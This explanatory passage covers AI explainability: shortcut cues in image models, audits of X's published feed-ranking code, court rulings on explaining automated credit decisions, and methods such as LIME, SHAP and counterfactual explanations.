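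CLIP, the general image model from OpenAI that PubMedCLIP was adapted from, behaved the same way. It matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers pasted that kind of logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of a fully supervised network fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Two other unsupervised models did not rely on the logo, but they did rely on people in pictures of fish. On a set of pictures that all contained people, the accuracy of one fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and that of the other from 83.1% to 75.6%.

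Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text inside an image makes this much easier. People wrote those captions, which complicates the label "unsupervised". The comparison therefore shows less about the absence of human input than about what each training task rewards.

Their factory example uses no deep network. The program scores a product photograph by its distance from the nearest photographs of flawless products, a rule as easy to state as k-means. It missed 4% of defective items in the original test. When the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out fine grain, it missed 26%. The program had been counting meaningless grain as evidence of defects, and nobody could have learned that from the one-sentence rule.

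Once the team knew the cues, they could remove them. Blurring the factory photographs restored nearly all the lost performance, and deleting the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy on the logo pictures back to 85.0%. The team argues that such repairs should be made in the shared model, because otherwise every developer who builds on it must find and fix the same fault. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls these shared models "a single point of failure".

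### Language models use both kinds of training

Large language models fall between learning with labels and learning without them. They first learn by self-supervision, as Radford and colleagues' network did with reviews. Developers then train them further on feedback about their answers from people or other models, which makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

Feedback adds labels, but each one applies to a whole answer. A rater who prefers a polite reply to a rude one does not identify which of the model's internal values made the reply polite. Researchers can now search a language model for features without starting from a list of concepts, but someone still has to interpret the results.

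Training with labels in the second stage does not necessarily correct flaws learned in the first. Kauffmann and colleagues, who tested only image models, found that their X-ray classifier inherited PubMedCLIP's reliance on the lettering in the images, even though it had learned from real diagnoses.

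## What did outsiders learn when X published its recommendation code?

X, the social network formerly named Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed in stages since March 2023. The feed, which users see when they open the app, selects a few dozen posts for each user from a pool of millions. People who post on X often suspect the company of promoting some accounts and hiding others. X is the only major social network to have published any such code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

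The feed's basic design has stayed the same. The system gathers candidate posts, and a neural network predicts how likely the viewer is to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula multiplies each probability by a *ranking weight*, a number chosen by X's staff, and adds up the results. Unlike the weights a network learns in training, there are only a few dozen ranking weights, and each belongs to a named action. Outsiders have learned more about the formula than about the network.

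### Hand-set numbers in 2023, zeros in 2025

When Twitter released the first code on March 31, 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A list of ranking weights in a documentation file attracted the most attention. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two University of St. Gallen researchers who later audited the code, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author responded to the reply in some way. Engadget and New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) both reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets. The correct figure was 13.5, because a retweet counted as much as two likes.

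The 2023 code also contained a rule that many users had suspected. If an author paid for a blue checkmark, the rule multiplied their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

X did not publish the trained networks or the data. Fortune (2023) described the machine-learning models behind the feed as "undefined" and quoted a critic who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code). X did publish the ranking weights, but they were soon out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, noticed that X had changed the weights file once before the institute published its analysis.

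Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to that code, in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today was not quite right that X never updated it.

The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in one batch. Much of the new material connected the feed to Grok, a large language model from Musk's AI company xAI. When X switches this part on, the system receives Grok's labels for each post, including spam, violence, low quality and political inclination. But the new code revealed less about the scoring formula than the old documentation file had. It listed 30 ranking weights and set them all to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. These values are placeholders because X's servers load the real ones while the program runs.

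### An audit that started from the feed

Bekavac and Mayer's November 2026 audit covers this older repository and its 2025 update. Such work is unusual. In a review they cite, only one of 176 studies of platform algorithms had inspected source code.

The repository has about 615,000 lines across dozens of services, too many to realistically read in full. Bekavac and Mayer listed the parts that X had described as active or new, then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, until the path ended or left the repository. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help follow references between files and checked every claim against the code themselves. They discarded any component that the current feed never calls.

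They then sorted the components into four classes by how much a reader could find out:

| Class | What the code shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Dropping posts more than 48 hours old |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | Reducing the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service and what comes back | The network that predicts likes and replies |
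| IV, opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to appear |

A single post passes through most of these classes. Bekavac and Mayer traced how a paying subscriber's reply reaches a viewer who does not follow the subscriber. The code retrieves the reply from one of about 35 sources, and X's settings determine which of them run. It checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old, which anyone can verify. It then fetches the author's checkmark from a user database and sends everything to Navi, a network not included in the release, which returns 15 probabilities. The formula combines these into a score, which the code multiplies by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 56.25% of the original score, unless X has changed those two numbers on its servers.

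Bekavac and Mayer found 13 *dead ends*, places where code that the feed uses depends on something the release lacks. Two are the ranking networks, Navi and an alternative named Phoenix that was switched off by default. Three concern how Grok produces its labels, what the labels mean, and which topic each of its topic scores refers to. Six are scores, lists and products that X maintains elsewhere, such as the evergreen list and the process that assigns gold and gray checkmarks. The last two are the values of the ranking weights and the switches that turn whole components on or off.

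Old code could also mislead outsiders. The 2025 update left in place three pipelines from 2023 that the new feed does not use. These files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the repository, including one that let posts by verified authors reach strangers more easily. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether the feed still used the files, they would have reported 36 more gaps in a system that X had stopped running.

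The checkmark shows how a company can publish more code while its decisions become harder to read. In 2023, anyone could find the checkmark's multiplier of 4 in the code. By 2025 the multiplier was gone and the checkmark was one of the inputs to Navi. It may still raise an author's score, lower it, or do either depending on the other inputs, but no line of code shows which. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matching posts with and without the checkmark, but that requires the trained network.

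According to a comment in the code, Grok's political label is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released ranking code that uses it. However, the system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each identified viewer. This logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell from the release whether X turned it on or what other services might do with the counts.

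### A rewritten system in 2026

In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the old one. In the new version, Phoenix ranks the posts. It is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, and X's engineers adapted it from an early version of Grok. They announced that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (PPC Land, 2026). A hand-engineered feature is an input that people designed, such as a reputation score for a post's author. Phoenix uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions, and it learns during training what in that history matters.

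The new repository had just under 10,000 lines, about one-sixtieth the size of the old one, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The comparison is rough because X had left a lot out. But the new repository is probably smaller partly because X had moved some decisions from readable code into trained weights.

According to PPC Land, the release left out the values of the ranking weights, the trained network, its training data, and the advertising code that Musk had promised ten days earlier. X said it had withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". Musk defended the release by saying that users could at least watch the company struggle to improve a "dumb" algorithm.

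John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave a pretence of transparency, since nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, also told Engadget that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". He said that the 2023 version had ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, but the Knight Institute's analysis shows that the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The rewrite changed the information that the network uses to predict them.

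X met part of Lazzaroni's objection on May 15, 2026, when xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's introduction, announced a version that outsiders could run from start to finish. It came with a small trained Phoenix of two layers, about 3 gigabytes in size. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it a "toy" that ranks a sample of sports posts, and estimated that the network X uses is at least ten times larger in every dimension. The small network lets programmers confirm some facts about the architecture, such as that it scores each post independently of the other candidates. But it has its own weights, so its rankings are no evidence of how the large one ranks posts. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) adds that the May version still lacked the ranking settings.

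X published those settings on August 13, 2026. According to Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the release included the ranking weights, the filters that keep posts out of the feed, the systems that detect spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix. Outsiders can run this code on artificial data with smaller versions of the network. The release made the repository 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that you could run the ranker "yourself outside the company" and that engineers would consider improvements from the public. X said it wanted to let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach".

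### Working out a score

With the August release, a reader can calculate a post's score by hand, given the network's predictions:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability of the action)

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The table uses four of them, with X's ranking weights and invented probabilities. Post A is a holiday photograph and post B is an angry comment about an election. Both are being ranked for the same viewer.

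| Action | Ranking weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Score | | | 0.108 | | 0.173 |

As the table shows, B ranks higher even though the viewer is less likely to like it, because the viewer is more likely to reply to it and a reply has ten times the ranking weight of a like.

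Other rules adjust the score and are just as easy to apply. If the viewer does not follow B's author, the code multiplies B's score by 0.75, reducing it to 0.130. If B is also that author's second post in the batch, the code multiplies the result by 0.625, and B falls to 0.081, below A. If the viewer and A's author follow each other, the ranking weight for replies to A rises from 5 to 20, raising A's score to 0.258. X could truthfully explain any of these changes to a user in one sentence.

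The ranking weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the likes and reports it already has. Many readers misunderstood this and divided the weight for reports, 234, by the weight for likes, 0.5, to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov says X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the difference. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.023.

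X also argues in its comment that groups of users cannot bury a post simply by reporting it together. JOPR is more cautious, noting that although the formula subtracts nothing for past reports, those reports could still influence the network's later training or X's moderation systems.

Like FICO's credit models, the formula uses a weighted sum, but its inputs are a neural network's predictions rather than facts the user can check. If Phoenix had predicted a 0.08% chance of a report on B instead of 0.05%, B's score would have fallen to 0.103 and A would have ranked first. Readers of the published code cannot tell why the network would predict one probability rather than the other.

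### What the August release left closed

Although the August code belongs to the new system, it answers some of the questions that Bekavac and Mayer had asked about the old one:

| Dead end in the 2025 code | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Values of the ranking weights | X published values for the new system |
| Phoenix | X published the training and running code, but not the trained weights it uses |
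| Navi | Still unpublished, but Phoenix has taken its place |
| Scores for shared interests | X published code for SimClusters, the system behind them |
| On/off switches | Many defaults are visible, but some settings differ between groups of users in experiments |
| Grok's labels | Many label names are visible, but the instructions to the language model are not |

JOPR mentions neither the evergreen list nor the gold and gray checkmarks, so those gaps may remain.

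The ranking weights were perhaps the most useful item on the audit's list, because they show which behaviour X chooses to reward. Publishing them moves the formula from Class II to Class I on Bekavac and Mayer's scale, if X actually uses the published values.

X could close several remaining gaps by releasing more files. With the trained Phoenix network and their own records, users could reproduce their feeds, then delete a month of likes from their history and see which posts moved. Researchers could run the same post through the network for thousands of simulated viewers and measure whether it favours one political side. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that the training data would be especially valuable, because a network that learns from biased data can remain biased whatever else its designers do. X's secrecy prevents this work, although the company could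 reasonably refuse to publish its users' private histories.

None of these files would contain a readable reason for a prediction of 4%. Thickstun told Engadget that such decisions are becoming impossible for even X's own engineers to understand. Gregor Wiedemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions by provoking anger. A network that learns from reactions could therefore tilt the feed to the right even if no line of code specifies this. The published code cannot show whether this happens, because the same code would run with a network that leaned left.

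Grok's labels would pose a further problem. The old system stores one set of labels for each post, but a language model may label the same post differently if an auditor runs it again. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors would need the stored labels as well as Grok's instructions and weights. They intend their list of dead ends partly as a guide for researchers who request data from X under European law.

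### Is this the code that X runs?

All these findings depend on the released code matching the code X actually runs, which outsiders cannot check. Bekavac and Mayer say that their results describe only the released code. X could change a ranking weight on its servers, or add a rule for one account, without changing the public repository. Slashdot readers raised this objection within a day of the site's post about the August release.

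X's new "Under the Hood" tool lets selected users download a summary of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month. They can then look up in the code what each label does. This may be enough to explain why a post stopped reaching strangers. But X supplies both the summary and the code, so the two could agree and still omit something.

In July 2026, Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers with access to the servers could compare the programs and settings there with the public files. They would also have to compare the trained weights of Phoenix, since X can change the whole feed by retraining the network, without editing any code. They would have to repeat these checks regularly, because a match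 one week doesn't show that the system will still match the next.

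## What do courts and regulators accept as an explanation?

X chose what to publish about its feed, but lenders and credit bureaus have less choice, because data-protection and credit laws entitle a refused customer to some explanation of the decision. These laws rarely require companies to disclose source code or model weights. European courts have spent several years working out how much a company must explain, to whom, and how to check whether the explanation is true.

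### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

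The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had violated this right, but did not specify what the company had to hand over. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the complainant, CK, already had enough information, although the company had sent her nothing new.

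CK took the matter to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. Richard de la Tour (2024) lists the expert's requirements in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the EU's highest court. CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value entered for each factor, and the rules for turning data into values. She should also receive the details of at least 25 comparable people whom the company had scored with the same formula at about the same time, so that she could calculate their scores herself and check whether the formula was the real one. This would test the explanation's faithfulness, which the Vienna court had good reason to want because the company's earlier answer appeared to be false.

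The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give an intelligible explanation even if its system is complicated.

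The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can give this counterfactual explanation without examining the network's internal workings. The ruling itself only allows a national court to find such information sufficient, although the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) presents it as compulsory.

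Richard de la Tour had also expected companies to disclose their criteria and the weighting of each. For a simple scorecard, that comes close to disclosing the formula. A neural network is non-linear, so it has no fixed weighting for each criterion. The Court's answer does not mention weighting, which makes it easier for a network's owner to comply but also leaves more room for vague explanations.

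The ruling helped less with CK's other problem, that the company had apparently misinformed her. Richard de la Tour wanted the explanation to be complete enough for her to verify the link between the company's criteria and her result. The Court's answer does not include this requirement. It does require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, but she would have to trust that explanation too, unless an official checked it.

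An Austrian statute had generally denied people access to information whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not permit such a rule. A company that considers its method a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see, though the customer must be told something.

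### How German courts applied the ruling

National courts then had to turn "procedure and principles" into orders that a company can follow. Two months later, a German regional court issued an unusually concrete order in LG Bayreuth (2025), requiring a credit bureau to list each item of data behind a customer's scores and to state what the score would have been without that item.

Removing one item at a time can hide an item's effect. Suppose a bureau lowers a score from 90 to 84 if someone has applied for any credit card in the past year, and a customer has applied for two. Deleting either application leaves the score at 84, so neither seems to matter, but deleting both raises it to 90. The Bayreuth court anticipated this and ordered that if several similar items make no difference individually, the bureau must group them and give the score without the whole group. The order does not cover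 dissimilar items that interact, such as a new job and a new address, although a network can easily learn such combinations.

The most important German cases concern SCHUFA, a credit bureau that says it holds data on about 68 million people (vzbv, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four customers' demands for an explanation. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these cases. SCHUFA had sent a man a table of the scores it had given companies about him, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores requested by the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference.

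The court held that such a table is not enough. If the score counts as an automated decision, SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at each rating, how it weighed the types of data against one another, and any obvious discrepancy, such as the gap between 2% and 22%. It does not have to disclose a complex formula, but it cannot refuse to explain merely by calling its method a trade secret.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the customers. The federal court held that customers have a right to an explanation only if someone else, such as a bank, relied heavily on the score. Customers seldom know how a bank reached its decision, so the court made this reliance easier to prove. If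 SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around that time, judges will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can rebut this.

Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof. Three weeks before the ruling, the legal scholar Ruth Janal had complained that German civil courts had mostly not changed their practice despite the CJEU's judgments (Janal 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). The presumption addresses part of that complaint.

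The federal court also found that the GDPR gives customers no right to information about how scientifically sound a score is. For example, SCHUFA's data include the number of addresses a person has used. A customer may learn how much having several addresses counted against them, but cannot use the GDPR to find out whether people with several addresses default more often.

### A learning system in France and a formula in Italy

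The CJEU's test applies to any automated decision, whether or not the system learned from data. France's Constitutional Council had already considered learning systems specifically in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, which upheld a law that allows public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The authority must also control the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and intelligibly how it applied the system to that person. The Council concluded that authorities may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

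This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. A network whose weights are fixed after training does not change during use, and an authority that tests and approves every retrained version can argue that it has validated the changes. The duty to explain is harder to meet, because fixing the weights does not make them easier to read.

In judgment 2270 of April 2019, Italy's Council of State ruled in favour of teachers whose posts had been allocated by a program in a national recruitment drive. Some had been sent to distant provinces for reasons they could not discover. The court regarded an algorithm used by the administration as an administrative rule in mathematical form. It held that citizens must be able to know this rule fully, including who wrote it, how it produces decisions, and which data and priorities it uses. The administration must also explain the technical formula by translating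 it into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand.

Such a translation is possible only if the formula implements a legal rule. Engineers wrote the teachers' program to carry out recruitment rules, so a judge could compare the program with those rules. The bank's network learned from old loans, and nobody gave it a lending rule. A lawyer could get little closer to one than "Refuse people who resemble past defaulters", which describes almost every credit model. A public authority that wanted to use a network under the Italian test would first have to extract a rule from it.

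### Other legal duties to explain

Several other laws require explanations from lenders, platforms and users of AI:

| Law | Who must explain | What they must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations using certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Start date open to dispute |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lenders that use automated credit checks | The logic and risks of the check, and a human review | Due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
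| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms | The main criteria of their recommendation systems and why some matter more | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Data for regulators and approved researchers; for regulators, also an account of how algorithms work | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | The specific main reasons for refusing credit | In force |

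Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU then postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so the delay may not cover it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply. Article 86 will be most useful to people who were refused by a human official relying on an AI system's output, because the GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone.

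Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose, in plain language, roughly the kind of information in X's list of ranking weights. It does not require them to explain why a network predicted that a particular user would reply to a post. Under Article 40, regulators can also require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and approved researchers can request unpublished data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

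American credit law requires less explanation than the CJEU's ruling. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant the main factors it actually counted against them, not just that their score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four factors is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

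One method the same commentary accepts is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just qualified. This works for a scorecard, but a lender using a neural network must first choose how to divide the score among the inputs, and different methods can produce different reasons. In a 2022 circular, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons. Agencies can withdraw circulars, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

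### What should outsiders ask for?

Courts have mostly decided against handing over formulas because people cannot read them. Some computer scientists also object that disclosure proves too little even to an expert. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system to account. It is not sufficient because, even if the published program for a visa lottery is fair, an official could rerun it until a favoured applicant won.

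Kroll and colleagues propose that organizations prove they followed a fixed procedure, which they can do without publishing it. A bank, for example, would first publish a *cryptographic commitment* to its network, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. The bank would make a similar commitment to each applicant's data. With each decision it would then issue a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed network gives that decision for the committed data but reveals nothing else. An applicant could confirm that the bank had not made an exception in their case, and a court could order the bank to open the commitments to an expert.

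X could use the same technique to show that it runs the network it describes. But such a proof shows only that an organization applied its rule consistently. A network that refused everyone from one district would pass, so Kroll and colleagues also want designers to build in checks for properties such as non-discrimination.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that seeing inside a system is enough to govern it. Their *Seeing without knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency. A company can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they learn, and a system that keeps changing may no longer match what outsiders saw. X's releases illustrate all three problems. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, institutions and software, not only the code. This is useful advice for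 a regulator investigating a platform, but someone challenging a single loan refusal cannot carry out that kind of examination alone.

To test what the public could find out about government algorithms, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 open-records requests to agencies in 23 American states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They asked about programs that predict, for example, crime or the risk of child abuse. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its predictive formula and substantial detail on how it had been developed. Contractors' secrecy was one reason, but many agencies had never asked for or created the necessary records. Brauneis and Goodman want agencies to document what a program predicts and why, which data its designers used or left out, which policy choices they made, and how well the program performed in tests.

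These records would be more useful than the weights for deciding whether to use a system at all. A validation study can show that a risk score is wrong twice as often for one group as for another, which someone reading the weights would probably never notice. This is roughly the kind of evidence that German borrowers cannot obtain through the GDPR right to an explanation. To get it, they would need a regulator or a law like those that Brauneis and Goodman used, but such laws generally cover public bodies, not private credit bureaus.

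In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Someone built it for a purpose, chose its data, and judged it good enough to use. People can understand it through its design and goals, or by studying its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll suspects that calling systems inscrutable lets organizations avoid responsibility for these choices, and he wants lawmakers to demand better engineering instead of accepting inscrutability as an excuse.

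Kroll is right that a bank has failed to do its work if it cannot explain what its network was trained to predict or how often the network is wrong. But Kroll also counts knowing a system's purpose and behaviour as understanding it. Although that knowledge may justify using the network, it does not explain why the network refused a particular applicant.

### Can people explain their own decisions?

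Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, and that they will make up a story if asked why they hired someone. He would regulate networks by their performance.

There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked directly. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) draws on research of this kind to argue that critics apply a double standard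 when they demand an account of a network's inner workings, since nobody expects a judge to describe their own neurons. The paper proposes that a network's owner should instead give the kind of practical reasons that people give one another.

Performance is a reasonable test for a medical scanner, since doctors eventually learn which patients were ill. It works less well for loans, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and those are the people who want to complain.

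The applicant also needs a reason so that they can contest the decision, and the CJEU treats this as the main purpose of the GDPR right. If a loan officer says the applicant's debts are too high, the applicant can show that they have paid one off. The officer, a manager or a judge then has to respond, even if the debts weren't the officer's real motive for refusing the loan.

Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this, because they too prefer practical reasons to technical detail. But a network, unlike an officer, is not bound by the reason given for its decision. If the bank writes "debts too high" and the network would refuse the applicant even with no debts, lowering the debts will not change the decision. Even an accurate reason may not be enough to challenge a decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany found that the most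 popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. An applicant may learn that their postcode lowered their score and still have to argue, on other grounds, that it should not have counted.

The comparison with people also overlooks that a bank can rerun its network without one of the applicant's debts in a fraction of a second, while nobody can make a loan officer forget a debt and decide again. Requiring the bank to check its stated reasons this way holds it to a higher standard than the officer, but one that is much easier for the bank to meet.

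## Can one decision be explained without reading the network?

Three widely used methods explain a single decision by rerunning the network on altered inputs, without examining its weights. A *local surrogate* is a simple model that approximates the network near one case. *Shapley values* divide the network's output among the inputs. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. These explanations mean different things, but people often confuse them.

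### LIME: a simple copy near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a local surrogate called LIME. The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. It makes thousands of copies with some parts removed at random and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum with a limited number of terms, say ten words, so as to make this total small:

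sum over all copies of (closeness to the original) × (network's output − surrogate's output)²

Copies that resemble the original therefore count for more. The numbers in the fitted sum are the explanation.

In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. Online workers with no training in machine learning then read LIME's explanations and marked words to delete, and the retrained classifiers did better on the websites.

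Ribeiro and colleagues also built a deliberately bad image classifier that called any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students, and 10 trusted it to work well in the real world. When the students saw the same pictures with the patches LIME highlighted, only 3 still did, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

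LIME cannot explain every decision in terms of removable parts. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. A weighted sum also fits poorly if the network's output is strongly nonlinear near the case, although LIME can report how good the fit is. Because the copies are random, the explanation is uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

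### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the inputs. The payoff is the difference between the network's output for this case and a baseline, the output when it knows none of the inputs. The program reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how much each changes the output. Since the order can matter, it averages over all orders. The result for input i is its Shapley value:

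φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S ranges over every group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

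Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and the values must add up to the output. A missing input must get a value of zero. If the network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's value must not fall. LIME also explains an output as a sum of contributions, and it produces the Shapley values when it uses one particular measure of closeness.

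Most networks cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the outputs. Programs often draw these values independently of the known inputs, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. An exact calculation for 20 inputs needs 1,048,576 combinations, so programs usually estimate the SHAP values from a sample of these combinations.

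### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for altered inputs x′ that minimize

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

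The first term measures how far the network's output for the altered case, f(x′), is from the desired output y′. The second measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues calculate the distance d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Adding the changes without squaring them tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

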